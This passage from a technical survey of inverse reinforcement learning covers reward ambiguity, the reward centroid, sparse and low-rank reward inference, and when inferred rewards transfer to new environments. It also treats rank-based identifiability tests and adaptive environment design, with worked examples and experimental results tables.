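Lazzati and Metelli's later proposal is a compromise between the best and worst cases. The learner averages all the rewards in a bounded part of the feasible set and plans with this average, called the reward centroid. Bounding the rewards themselves would favour policies that are optimal under a larger share of the bounded rewards. Lazzati and Metelli instead bound the value function and the penalties, and prove that every deterministic policy then has an equal share. They present this as a mathematical device for choosing fairly between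 explanations, and don't claim that people's rewards follow such a distribution.

For a strictly optimal person, the resulting average is 1 for the demonstrated action in each state the person visits and 0 for the other actions there. In unvisited states, it is 1/k for every action, where k is the number of actions. The free values are as often positive as negative, so they cancel in the average and leave only the penalties.

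Up to a constant, the centroid is the familiar reward that gives people 0 for whatever they do and −1 for anything else. For soft-optimal people, it is instead log π(a | s), which is also the reward inferred by treating them as myopic. Fu and colleagues examined this reward in 2017 and found that it could lead to errors in new environments.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that a machine planning with the centroid acts optimally for the true reward in the original environment. They also give bounds on how many trajectories are enough to estimate the centroid. If a strictly optimal person visits ten states, and the rarest appears in one trajectory in 20, 106 trajectories are enough to find the centroid exactly with 95 per cent confidence. The bound for soft-optimal people is much higher. With ten states, four actions and no action rarer than 5 per cent, it is about 42 million trajectories to estimate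 every reward to within 0.1, though fewer may be enough in practice.

In a new environment, the machine is guaranteed only to do best on average over the chosen rewards. Even the equal treatment of policies may fail there. In the earlier example of a side lane that fills with traffic, the driver should switch to the tight bay once the probability of getting stuck at each step exceeds 8/9. The centroid gives 1 for each attempt to drive on, whether or not the car moves, so the lane is always worth 10 in total, while the tight bay, with two actions, is worth 4.5. A machine using the centroid would therefore keep choosing the lane even if no car could ever leave it.

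In their simulations, Lazzati and Metelli used a 10-by-10 grid in which a person moved right for a few steps and then stopped. They then reversed the effects of the arrow actions. The machine replayed the person's actions wherever it could, much like a machine designed to match the person's occupancy of states and actions as closely as possible. They did not measure how much value the machine would lose under a true reward, and they leave open which applications the method suits.

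### Few changes or few features

Shehab and colleagues rely on structure instead of averages. They study soft-optimal people who face a deadline and whose rewards may change over time. This makes the ambiguity worse, because there is now a free number for each state at every step. Their first rule is to choose the explanation in which the reward changes least often. ("Sparse" in their title refers to these rare changes, not to rewards in only a few states.)

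The algorithm works backwards from the deadline. It finds the longest final stretch of time that a constant reward can explain, then does the same for the time before that stretch. Shehab and colleagues prove that this always finds the smallest possible number of reward changes, and in a reasonable amount of computing time. The person's actual reward may have changed more often.

The test used a five-by-five grid with 50 time steps and five changes of reward. The algorithm found all five changes at the right times when given either the exact policy or 8 million trajectories. With 1 million trajectories it found 3.5 changes on average, and with 200,000 it found only 1.1. When data are scarce, the rule therefore makes people's rewards seem to change less often than they do.

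It can also be wrong with perfect data. As before, someone who likes being in C goes right from A more often the further away the deadline is. Someone who cares only about the act of going right, and gradually loses interest in it, could behave exactly the same way. The algorithm would attribute a constant liking for C to both.

The second rule selects rewards that combine as few features as possible, where the features aren't known in advance. If we write the rewards at each time as the columns of a matrix, the number of features needed is the matrix's rank. Minimising the rank is computationally hard, so Shehab and colleagues minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard substitute that usually gives a low rank but doesn't guarantee the lowest.

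To test this, they simulated someone whose interest in two places, home and water, varied over time. They learned the rewards in an open grid, then used them to predict behaviour in one grid with barriers and another with sticky squares. The scores are log-likelihoods, so values closer to zero are better.

| Source of the predictions | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
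| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Fewest features | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Old policy, copied unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Maximum entropy, constant reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Weights that drift at random | −1.355 | −1.278 |

The low-rank rule comes close to the true reward in both grids. Because maximum entropy assumes that the reward never changes, it does worse than copying the old policy, even though Shehab and colleagues gave it the true features. The method with drifting weights assumes the kind of change that took place, but still does worse than copying in the grid with barriers. An inferred reward can therefore be less useful in a new environment than no reward at all. The low-rank rule could be expected to succeed in this test because the simulated person cared about only two things.

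## When does the ambiguity cause harm?

Copying the old policy did not work well in the two altered grids because the person would have behaved differently there. In the original grid, a copy would have been perfect, so the machine would not have needed a reward function.

### When copying is enough

Amin and colleagues study a learner that proposes a policy for each task. If the policy loses at least some small amount ε, it counts as a mistake and the person demonstrates what they would have done. If the task reward is always zero and the environment never changes, the learner makes at most one mistake, because it can copy the first demonstration from then on. Amin and colleagues expect much the same when tasks are merely similar. The learner finds out little from such tasks, but it already mostly knows what to do in them. An unfamiliar task is more likely to cause a mistake, which may then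 teach the learner something about θ.

Replaying a demonstration doesn't work when chance plays a large part. On a motorway, for instance, the traffic is different on every trip. Abbeel and Ng therefore match the person's averages instead of their exact movements. Let μ(π) be the discounted feature totals of a policy π and w the person's unknown weights, so that the value of the policy is w · μ(π). If a machine's totals are within a distance ε of the person's, then

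|w · μ(machine) − w · μ(person)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(machine) − μ(person)‖ ≤ ε

for every w of length at most 1. The weights enter the bound only through their length, so the machine can perform about as well as the person without knowing what the person values.

To find such a policy, the algorithm starts with an arbitrary one and looks for the weights under which the person beats it by the widest margin. It computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to a list, and looks for weights under which the person beats every policy on the list. It stops when no weights give the person a margin above ε. The machine can then pick a policy from the list at random at the start of each trip, with probabilities that bring its average totals as close as possible to the person's.

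In the left-or-right example, let the features be visits to each state and let the first policy be "go left". The weights that most favour the person's behaviour over this policy are proportional to (0, −1, 1). The best policy for these weights is to go right, which matches the person's behaviour exactly, so the search ends without revealing anything about A.

With ten features and γ = 0.9, Abbeel and Ng's bound implies that about 12,000 trajectories are enough for the machine to come within 0.1 per step of the person's performance with 95 per cent confidence. The guarantee weakens gradually if the features don't quite capture the true reward. But it applies only in the environment where the demonstrations took place.

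### A test for harmless ambiguity

Skalse and colleagues give a general test. Let f(θ) be the data that a person with reward θ produces, and let g(θ) be the answer that the learner wants, such as an optimal policy. The ambiguity is tolerable if

f(θ₁) = f(θ₂) implies g(θ₁) = g(θ₂)

for every pair of rewards. In other words, any two rewards that fit the same data must also give the same answer. The same data can pass the test for one question and fail it for another, as the person who goes right from A shows. The table assumes that rewards depend only on the state and leaves out ties.

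| Question | Do all the rewards that fit agree? |
|---|---|
| Which way should a machine go from A? | Yes, right |
| Which is better, B or C? | Yes, C |
| How much would the person lose by going left? | No, it could be any positive amount |
| If a machine could stay in A, should it? | No |

Skalse and colleagues also show that if the action values Q are too ambiguous for some purpose, so is anything computed from them, including a policy and any record of behaviour under that policy.

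In a fixed environment, most kinds of data are good enough for finding an optimal policy. One exception is error-free comparisons, where a person always correctly says which of two trajectories is better. Suppose the only choices in A are to stay or to toss a coin that leads to B or C. The rewards (0.4, 0, 1) and (0.7, 0, 1) for A, B and C rank all the possible trajectories in the same order, from reaching C at once down to reaching B at once. But the toss is worth 0.5 per step on average, so tossing is better under the first reward and staying is better under the second. A learner that mistakes the first reward for the second will stay, which leaves the person worse off, even though the learner knows all their comparisons and the environment hasn't changed. Comparisons with occasional errors can be more informative, because people make more errors when two trajectories are close in value.

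### One new option

Suppose the left-or-right environment now has an action that lets a person stay in A. The true reward is (0.32, 0, 0.8), but the learner has settled on the rival, (1, 0, 0.5), which fits the demonstration equally well. Under the rival, staying is worth 1 per step and going to C is worth 0.5, so the learner stays. It earns 0.32 per step under the true reward, 60 per cent less than the 0.8 it would have earned by going to C.

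| What the machine does | Value if the truth is (0.32, 0, 0.8) | Value if the truth is (1, 0, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the demonstration | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Plans with (1, 0, 0.5) | 0.32 | 1 |
| Plans with (0, −1, 1) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Plans with the true reward | 0.8 | 1 |

If rewards lie between −1 and 1, a third of the rewards that fit the demonstration place A above C. A learner that picked at random from all the rewards that fit would therefore stay one time in three, although this person prefers C.

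If the old occupancy is still possible in the new environment, a machine that copies it gets exactly the reward the person used to get, whatever θ is. The machine may miss a better option, as it does in the right-hand column, but unlike one that plans with an inferred reward, it can't do worse than before.

Adding an option is a drastic change, and a milder change may do no harm. Suppose we instead change the action "left" so that it returns the person to A with probability p and otherwise leads to B. A learner with the rival reward still goes right until p exceeds 10/11. At p = 0.95 it goes left and earns 0.21 per step instead of 0.8.

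Under other rewards, a smaller change is enough to make the learner switch to left. The reward (1, 0.49, 0.5) also fits the demonstration, but a learner using it switches once p exceeds 1/6. The demonstration doesn't show how much better C is than B, so the threshold can be as close to zero as we like. So if the person always acts optimally, no change is small enough to be safe under every reward that fits the demonstration.

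### How wrong can a transferred reward be?

Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger negative result for rewards that may depend on the next state. For any true reward, any change in the transition probabilities, and any choice of a number for each state–action pair, some reward meets two conditions. In the old environment, its average over next states equals the true reward's for every pair, so it produces the same behaviour there. In the new environment, its average equals the chosen number for every pair whose transition probabilities have changed.

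In the proof, the rewards for the possible next states of each changed pair must satisfy two equations, one for the old average and one for the new. The coefficients in each equation are probabilities that add up to 1, so if the two sets of probabilities differ, neither is a multiple of the other, and the equations always have a solution.

In the example where a coin leads from A to B or C, the true reward is 0 for B and 0.8 for C. If the chance of B rises from 50 to 51 per cent, the true average reward falls from 0.4 to 0.392. A reward of 4,980.4 for B and −4,979.6 for C also averages 0.4 under the old probabilities, but it averages 100 under the new ones.

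Skalse and colleagues conclude that demonstrations are too ambiguous to guarantee transfer to a different environment. As the example shows, though, a small change does great damage only if the learner considers enormous rewards possible. If all rewards must lie between −10 and 10, the new average must lie between 0.21 and 0.59. Under the theorem, the averages also stay the same wherever the transition probabilities do.

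Without next-state rewards, the theorem no longer applies. If people are soft-optimal and the reward depends on the state and action, only potential shaping remains. When the transition probabilities change, the shaping terms no longer cancel completely, and the error for each state–action pair is

γ × (the old average of Φ over the next states − the new average).

With ten states and four actions, under the theorem, 40 averages can take any values independently if all the transition probabilities change. Shaping can vary only ten potentials, and adding the same constant to all of them has no effect. The inferred reward is therefore far from arbitrary, but it can still be wrong enough to cause harm. In the earlier example where someone swaps the two actions in A, a machine that has learned a penalty of 8 for "left" goes right, arrives in B, and earns nothing.

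Restricting rewards to states doesn't remove the danger either. The rival (1, 0, 0.5) is a state reward, so the loss from staying in A doesn't depend on the theorem. Informative mistakes by the person wouldn't help, because no state leads to A, so A's reward would remain unknown.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when transfer is safe for soft-optimal people. They count transfer as safe if every reward that fits the observed behaviour predicts the same behaviour under all transition probabilities near the original ones and any limits that rules place on behaviour. This holds if and only if the learner knows the reward up to an added constant. One environment never provides that much information if there are at least two states and any state–action reward is possible.

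A learner can recover the reward exactly if it knows that the reward is a weighted sum of certain features and no combination of those features has the same effect as potential shaping. With ten states and four actions, shaping accounts for 10 of the 40 dimensions, so up to 30 features can meet this second condition if there are no rules to allow for. Anyone who knows the transition probabilities can check it with a rank calculation, but the calculation can't establish whether the person cares only about those features.

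Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set a weaker requirement and get a more encouraging result. They call an inferred reward ε-transferable if optimizing it produces behaviour that loses at most ε under the true reward in every environment of a given set. They prove that a reward learned from a single soft-optimal person can meet this requirement for small changes in the transition probabilities.

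They measure the change between environments geometrically. The shaping terms that are invisible in an environment form a subspace of the space of all rewards, and changing the transition probabilities tilts that subspace. The principal angles between the old and new subspaces describe the tilt. If an error was invisible in the old environment, only its component perpendicular to the new subspace is visible in the new one, and the size of that component is at most the size of the error times the sine of the largest angle. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises the result as a guarantee of local transfer when the largest angle is small.

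The positive result needs a limit on how large rewards can be, because the size of the error matters as much as the angle. Suppose someone goes right from A 80 per cent of the time because they like being in C, and the learner's reward differs from theirs by shaping. In a new environment, going right leads to B by accident with probability δ, but it is still the better action for them. If every potential is between −5 and 5, going right is also better under the learner's reward as long as δ is below 13 per cent. Without a limit on the potentials, some reward that fits the old behaviour makes going left better for any δ above zero. This is why the 2023 paper can rule out exact transfer to nearby environments while the 2024 paper allows approximate transfer.

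In practice, the harm depends largely on whether the learning method mixes facts about the environment into the reward. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment in which Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged ant to walk and then disabled two of its legs. One ant had learned by generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a classifier to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's and rewards the learner for fooling it. The classifier compares how often the two visit each state and take each action. Those frequencies depend on how the body works, and the ant failed completely. Fu and colleagues' own method learns a separate shaping term to absorb such effects, and an ant trained on the remaining reward learned to crawl. Their proof that this method recovers the true reward up to a constant requires deterministic transitions and a reward that depends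 only on the state.

### The Lucas critique

Economists face the same problem. Under the Lucas critique, they should not rely on old decision rules when a policy changes. They usually estimate preferences instead, but that works only if the data and assumptions identify the right ones. Cao and colleagues draw this parallel. Any reward that fits people's behavior is enough to imitate them in their present environment, but predicting what they will do in another one may require the specific reward they have. Two economists could estimate different preferences that fit the same records equally well and disagree about the effects of a reform.

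Some predictions are safe all the same. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026), who identify classes of policy changes whose effects are the same under every reward that fits. A simple case is a known payment that leaves the transition probabilities alone. Suppose a soft-optimal person with λ = 1 goes right from A 80 per cent of the time, and someone now pays them a reward of 1 for going left. The share who go right falls to about 60 per cent, whether they like C or just like the act of going right. (If people always acted optimally, the economist couldn't predict even this, because the demonstration wouldn't show how large a payment would change their minds.)

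Regulations can also hide how much people want something. In an example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2023 paper, a soft-optimal person chooses between two actions with rewards of 0 and 2, and a rule limits the second action to 75 per cent of the time. This person could be an employee who prefers working at home but must spend a quarter of their days in the office. Without the rule they would work at home 88 per cent of the time, so they work at home as often as the rule allows.

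An economist who overlooks the rule will infer from the 75–25 split that the difference in reward is log 3, or 1.10, and will wrongly predict that abolishing the rule would change nothing. An economist who knows about the rule can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.10, which is not enough to predict the rise to 88 per cent.

### Concerns that never affect a choice

Ordinary circumstances, like rules, can prevent a driver's behaviour from revealing a preference. Suppose there is no task reward, and a driver gets a reward of 1 for each step in the roomy bay and 1 − c for each step in the tight bay, where c measures their concern for the neighbours. If the lane is worth 0.9 and the tight bay is worth 1 − c, the driver chooses the lane over the tight bay when c is above 0.1. A driver with c = 0.11 therefore behaves exactly like one with c = 100, and a driver with c = 0.05, who cares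 about the neighbours, behaves exactly like one who doesn't.

If traffic then makes cars in the lane get stuck half the time at each step, the lane is worth only 0.82. A driver with c = 0.5 should still take it, because the tight bay is worth only 0.5 to that driver. But a machine that has inferred c = 0.11 will calculate a value of 0.89 for the bay and park there, boxing in the neighbours.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) give an extreme example with two states and two actions. A person gets a reward of 1 in one state and 0 in the other, and whichever action the person takes, there is a 75 per cent chance of landing in the state without a reward. Since the choice has no effect, a soft-optimal person takes both actions equally often, and a learner that infers the exact opposite of the person's reward fits the behaviour perfectly. In a new environment where choices do matter, a machine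 that acts on the opposite reward loses about 4.81, on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step would total 10.

The same thing can happen with the concerns that Amin and colleagues want machines to learn, such as health and moral and legal principles. Someone who never has the chance to profit from breaking the law behaves the same whether or not they would take that chance. A concern can be detected from behaviour only if it changes a choice, and even then a strictly optimal choice shows only that the concern was strong enough to change it.

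If a person's behaviour never tests one of their principles, what the learner assumes about that principle depends on its rule for choosing among rewards. Many rules favour small rewards or start from a prior centred on zero, so the learner acts as if the person didn't have the principle. This is a particular problem for machines that can do things the person couldn't, because they will face choices the person never had to make.

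Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, measured how much ambiguity remains when the demonstrator is a language model. They trained a model to produce less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the known reward, then tried to infer that reward from pairs of completions, one from the trained model and one from the original. They treated each prompt as a state, each completion as an action, and the reward as a weighted sum of features of the text. They started from a Gaussian prior over the weights and tracked the spread of the posterior, using the logarithm of the product of the weights' variances.

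The spread shrank with more rounds of data. Training the original model on the inferred reward reduced toxicity about as much as training it on the true reward.

The spread can shrink while some weights remain as uncertain as before. If the completions in each pair differ in one feature but never in another, the variance of the first feature's weight might fall from 1 to 0.01 while the variance of the second's stays at 1. The measure of spread would still fall by 4.6. Each interaction also lasts only one step, so there are no later states and no ambiguity from potential shaping. The retraining test is mild because it uses the reward for the same kind of task that produced the data.

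Bou and colleagues also measure how much the plausible rewards disagree about each completion. This measurement is more useful for unfamiliar prompts, because an auditor can use it to flag those where the inferred reward is unreliable.

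## What can be learned by changing the environment?

A learner that knows where its inferred reward is unreliable can look for better data there. In the left-or-right example, it could offer the person a choice between staying in A and moving to C. Suppose the task reward is still zero, but the learner can watch the person in several environments with the same states and θ.

### Finding the reward with gambles

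Amin and Singh first consider a learner who can build any environment out of the given states. Their procedure starts by finding the best and worst states. The learner pairs up the states and builds an environment in which one action keeps the person where they are and the other moves them to the partner state. A person who stays in s when they could move to s′ shows that θ(s) is at least θ(s′). If the learner sees the whole policy, they can test every pair in one environment and eliminate half of the candidates. With 100 states, seven environments are enough to find the best state and another seven to find the worst.

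The learner then compares every other state with the best and worst states, which it makes absorbing. In each remaining state, one action keeps the person there, and the other leads to the best state with probability p and to the worst state otherwise.

Under the true reward, (0.32, 0, 0.8), C is the best state and B the worst. Staying in A is worth 0.32 per step and the gamble is worth 0.8p, so the person stays if p is below 0.4 and gambles if it is above. The learner doesn't know this threshold, but it can start in the middle and halve the interval with each test.

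| Chance of C | Value of the gamble | The person's choice | Where the switch must lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | Gamble | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | Stay | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | 0.3 | Stay | 0.375 to 0.5 |
| 0.438 | 0.35 | Gamble | 0.375 to 0.438 |
| 0.406 | 0.325 | Gamble | 0.375 to 0.406 |
| 0.391 | 0.313 | Stay | 0.391 to 0.406 |

The switching point is A's reward on a scale where the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1. After six tests, the middle of the interval is always within 0.01 of the switching point. The first stage already ruled out the rival reward (1, 0, 0.5), because someone with that reward would have chosen A over C.

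Each state can have its own value of p, so one environment tests all the remaining states at once. For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, the learner needs 7 + 7 + 6 = 20 environments, and for a million states it needs 46. In general, the number of environments is of order log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the largest error allowed on the scale from 0 to 1.

The learner cannot determine the scale or the constant with any number of tests, because changing either leaves the switching point at 0.4. No environment can remove this representational ambiguity.

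The discount factor has no effect on the switching point either. The person stays in one state forever or enters an absorbing state, so γ scales the value of both options equally. A learner with the wrong γ would still get the right answer, whereas in a fixed environment the same error can reverse the inferred preference.

The procedure depends on people weighing outcomes by their probabilities. Someone who dislikes uncertainty might stay in A until the chance of C reached 0.6, and the learner would then place A at 0.6 instead of 0.4. The learner must also see the person's choice in every state. If it sees only trajectories, it must start the person in each state separately, so the number of demonstrations grows with the number of states.

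### Choosing from a limited set of environments

Amin and Singh call it unrealistic for a learner to be able to change an environment in any way it likes. A psychologist can put walls in a mouse's maze, for example, but can't make a step in one corner take the mouse to the opposite corner. They therefore also study a learner that has to choose from a given set of environments. It could try them all, but if demonstrations are hard to collect, it needs to know which environments to try first.

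Their rule aims to shrink the volume of the feasible set as fast as possible. For each available environment, the learner calculates how much volume would be eliminated if the person gave the least informative response still possible. It then chooses the environment where this guaranteed reduction is largest.

After the person has gone right from A, the learner knows that θ(C) is at least θ(B). If it now offers a choice between A and C, picking A eliminates two-thirds of the remaining rewards, but picking C eliminates only a third. If it offers a choice between A and a coin toss that leads to B or C, either pick eliminates half. The rule therefore selects the choice with the coin toss. Repeating the choice between left and right has a guaranteed reduction of zero.

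This one-step-at-a-time rule comes close to the best possible strategy because experiments have diminishing returns. A result eliminates at least as much volume early on as it would later, when other results have already eliminated some of the same rewards. Suppose the best strategy can guarantee a certain reduction in volume using n environments. Amin and Singh show that each step of their rule closes at least 1/n of the remaining gap to that reduction, so after B steps the gap is at most e^(−B/n) of its original size. With n = 10, the rule needs about 46 environments to come within 1 per cent of that reduction.

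They tested the rule in 2016 on simulated 10-by-10 mazes whose walls the learner could choose. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0, and the discount factor was 0.8. In each round the learner sampled ten mazes, and 1,000 rewards from the feasible set, to estimate which maze would eliminate the most rewards. Finally, it selected a single reward with a version of Ng and Russell's linear programme. The error is the largest mistake in the reward of any one square, averaged over 20 simulations.

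| How the learner chose mazes | Number of mazes | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Best result from a single maze | 1 | Above 5 |
| Best random method | 25 | 0.97 |
| Adaptive rule | 16 | 0.97 |
| Adaptive rule | 25 | 0.27 |

The single-maze result is the best that Amin and Singh found among 100 random mazes and ten settings of the penalty on large rewards, so the learner could be wrong by half the main reward even in a good maze. An error of 0.97 is about what a learner would get by finding the main reward but missing one of the small ones. With an error of 0.27, the learner can tell squares worth 1 from squares worth nothing. The random methods had nearly stopped improving by the end, probably because the learner had little left to learn from new mazes of the same kind.

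In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) also designed mazes adaptively. Their simulated expert walked to the nearest of three goals while avoiding lava. By combining demonstrations from different mazes, the learner located all the goals and most of the lava. Lava is harder to find than goals because when the expert has no reason to cross a square, its behavior doesn't show whether that square is dangerous.

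### Why two environments can be enough

Amin and Singh assume strictly optimal people. Soft-optimal people reveal more about their reward in each environment, and Cao and colleagues prove that observing them in two environments can be enough to determine it up to a constant.

In one environment, the learner knows that θ(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)], but V can be any function of the states. If the same θ is behind the behaviour in two environments, both must give the same answer:

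λ log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)].

The learner knows the policies, the transition probabilities and the discount factors. The only unknowns are V₁ and V₂, which each have one value per state. Each state-action pair gives one linear equation, so ten states and four actions give 40 equations in 20 unknowns.

Suppose two different pairs of value functions solve these equations. Subtracting one set of equations from the other cancels the logarithms. If w₁ and w₂ are the differences between the two solutions, what remains is

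w₁(s) − γ₁E₁[w₁(s′)] = w₂(s) − γ₂E₂[w₂(s′)] for every state s and action a.

Each side of the equation is a change to the reward that doesn't affect behaviour in the corresponding environment, so any solution describes a change that the learner cannot detect in either environment. Constant functions always solve the equation if we choose the two constants to match. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if every solution includes at least one constant function. If w₁ equals a constant c, the two candidate rewards differ by (1 − γ₁)c for every state and action, so the learner knows θ up to a constant.

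In the left-or-right example, let λ = 1 and suppose that in a second environment "right" leads from B and C back to A, with everything else unchanged. In the old environment, both actions in B had the same effect and the person took them equally often, so their immediate rewards are equal. If the person now goes right from B more often than left, A must be a better state to be in than B. The action frequencies in B therefore give V₂(A) − V₂(B), and those in C give V₂(A) − V₂(C). Together they determine V₂ up to a constant, and V₂ determines θ.

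For example, suppose one person gets a reward of 0.15 for each step in C, and another gets the same plus 1 for each step that starts in A. In the old environment, both go right from A 80 per cent of the time, and we can't tell them apart however long we watch. In the new one, the first returns from B to A 52 per cent of the time and the second 66 per cent.

Changing the discount factor γ can also help. Two other people in the same environment both go right 80 per cent of the time when γ = 0.9, one because they like the act of going right and the other because they like being in C. When γ = 0.5, the first still goes right 80 per cent of the time, but the second does so only 54 per cent of the time, because most of the benefit of being in C comes later. However, we learn nothing about the reward in A by changing γ, because nobody can return there, whether they are patient or not.

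A learner usually can't change how patient someone is, but it can imitate a lower discount factor by ending the session at random. If someone's discount factor is 0.9 and each step has a 4/9 chance of being the last, they should weigh the future as if it were 0.5.

Cao and colleagues tried this with a randomly generated environment of ten states and five actions. Given only the optimal policy for γ = 0.95, the learner found incorrect rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly, and these rewards varied with the starting point. When they added the policy for γ = 0.25, all six starting points led to the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

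This is consistent with the much larger number of environments in Amin and Singh's bound. Cao and colleagues assume the learner knows the exact probability of every action and the noise level λ, so each environment provides a table of real numbers.

### A test for two environments

The value-distinguishing condition is hard to check as it stands, because it refers to all possible functions of the states. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a calculation. For each action a, they place the matrices I − γ₁P_a¹ and I − γ₂P_a² side by side, where P_a¹ and P_a² hold the transition probabilities for a in the two environments. They then stack the results for all the actions. With n states, the learner can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if

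rank of the stacked matrix = 2n − 1.

The matrix has 2n columns, but the constant functions keep its rank below 2n. In the three-state example, the test requires a rank of 5. Together, the original environment and the one with a way back to A pass. The original environment with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 fails with a rank of 4, because the reward in A is still undetermined.

For three environments, the required rank is 3n − 1. When only the discount factor changes, Rolland and colleagues find a simpler condition involving only the differences between the actions' transition matrices. Under the same condition, a single environment is enough to find a reward that depends only on the state.

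Two randomly chosen environments usually meet the rank condition. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 pairs with 18 states and five actions, and every pair had the required rank of 35. Two versions of a 100-square grid also met the condition when the person's moves went astray 40 per cent of the time in one and 20 per cent in the other.

The test fails when the state includes an exogenous variable, as it often does in real environments. An exogenous variable, such as the weather, depends only on its own past, so people can react to it but not influence it. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes such a variable, no number of environments identifies the reward up to a constant. For example, a driver may love or hate sunshine, but the choice of route doesn't affect the weather, so the driver takes the same routes in both cases.

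This kind of ignorance does no harm as long as nobody can control the variable. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a second rank test, which checks whether every reward that fits the observed environments also leads to optimal behaviour in a particular new one. The new environment passes if watching the person there would teach the learner nothing more about the reward.

One experiment used a grid with four wind directions that changed at random. The learner never identified the reward, but after watching people under four different wind patterns, it could train a machine to act optimally under any other pattern. Another experiment used a model of a firm that invests in equipment while its productivity fluctuates for outside reasons. The stacked matrix had a rank of 552, well short of the 799 required to identify the reward. Two versions of the model with mild fluctuations still allowed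 the learner to predict the firm's investment when the fluctuations were much larger.

### Environments that barely differ

A rank is a whole number, so a tiny change in the transition probabilities can be enough to pass the rank test. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed in 2024 that such a pass can be misleading. In their earlier two-state example, both actions have the same effect, so the opposite of the true reward fits the behaviour perfectly. They add a second environment in which one action in one state raises the chance of landing in the state without a reward by a small amount β. The pair of environments passes the test for any β above zero.

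If β is 0.01, a person with the true reward will avoid the worse action in that state 50.2 per cent of the time, and a person with the opposite reward will avoid it 49.8 per cent of the time. The learner would need to see about 130,000 choices in that state to tell which person it is watching with 95 per cent accuracy. With fewer, it could easily settle on the opposite reward, even though the theorem guarantees that exact policies would identify the true one.

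The underlying problem is one of linear algebra. Cao and colleagues note that small errors in the estimated policies or transition probabilities turn into large errors in the reward if the equations are badly conditioned. They measure this by the ratio of the largest singular value of the system to the second smallest. (The smallest is always zero, because of the constants.) Rolland and colleagues use the same second-smallest value, σ, in a version of their test for estimated transition probabilities. If the error in each estimated matrix is at most ε and there are k actions, the true environments pass the test whenever

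σ > ε√(2k) × the larger of γ₁ and γ₂.

With four actions, an error of 0.01 and discount factors of 0.9, σ must be above about 0.025.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour instead use the principal angles between the two environments' subspaces of invisible shaping terms. The smallest angle is always zero, again because both subspaces contain the constants, so the second principal angle is the informative one. They prove that if the inferred reward nearly explains the behaviour in both environments, it loses little in any new environment, with a bound proportional to

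1 / sin²(half the second principal angle).

Reducing this angle from 60 degrees to 6 makes the bound about 90 times as large. They acknowledge that the other factors in the bound also tend to be large, so the bound is better for comparing pairs of environments than for predicting actual losses. In a simulated grid, one expert acted under a north wind and the other under an east wind. Stronger winds increased the angle, and the inferred reward was then closer to the true reward and worked better under a south wind, which the learner had never seen.

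### Asking for the most useful demonstration

The newest work, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), combines adaptive choice of environments with soft-optimal behaviour. The learner has a finite set of environments and, after each demonstration, chooses one for the next. It estimates how much the person's behaviour in each environment would change if the reward changed slightly in any given direction. If behaviour would not change, demonstrations there contain no information about that direction. The learner keeps a running total of the information from past demonstrations and picks the environment that would add the most in the directions where that total is smallest.

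These estimates depend on the reward, which the learner doesn't yet know, so it first cycles through all the environments until its initial estimate is good enough. After that, the guaranteed bound on the loss falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the total number of trajectories. The rate depends on how many dimensions of the reward the environments can reveal, not on how many environments there are. Choosing environments this way helps most when few of them are informative. If only one maze in 100 reveals anything new, a learner that keeps cycling through them all wastes 99 of every 100 demonstrations.

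The experiments used 100 random mazes, each with 49 squares and three goals. Without a warm-up, the adaptive learner did as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did after 100. The version with a warm-up, which has the theoretical guarantee, caught up after about 60.

The learner often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. These mazes are informative because a soft-optimal person who can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that no square they can reach is better than the rest.

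A second set of experiments used random environments with 20 states and five actions. The learner had ten environments and 100 demonstrations. The table gives the worst loss in 1,000 new environments, first for training sets where the environments all differed from each other by similar amounts, then for sets where some were nearly alike and others were not.

| Method | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
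|---|---|---|
| Adaptive choice, no warm-up | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Adaptive choice after a warm-up | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' design method | 0.033 | 0.165 |
| Each environment in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Copying behaviour from one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |
| Reward inferred from one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |

When the environments differ evenly, using a variety of them matters far more than selecting them carefully, and taking them in turn works almost as well as choosing. Selection matters more when they differ unevenly. In both cases, a reward inferred from a single environment did worse than copying the behaviour.

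Choosing environments adaptively can't make up for a poor set to choose from. If none of the environments gives information about some direction of the reward, the learner's error in that direction remains however many demonstrations it collects, and the loss in a new environment may depend on that error. The guarantees also assume that the learner knows λ and the relevant features of the reward. An appendix extends them to people who don't fit the model, with an extra loss that grows with the misfit.

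### Does the person stay the same?

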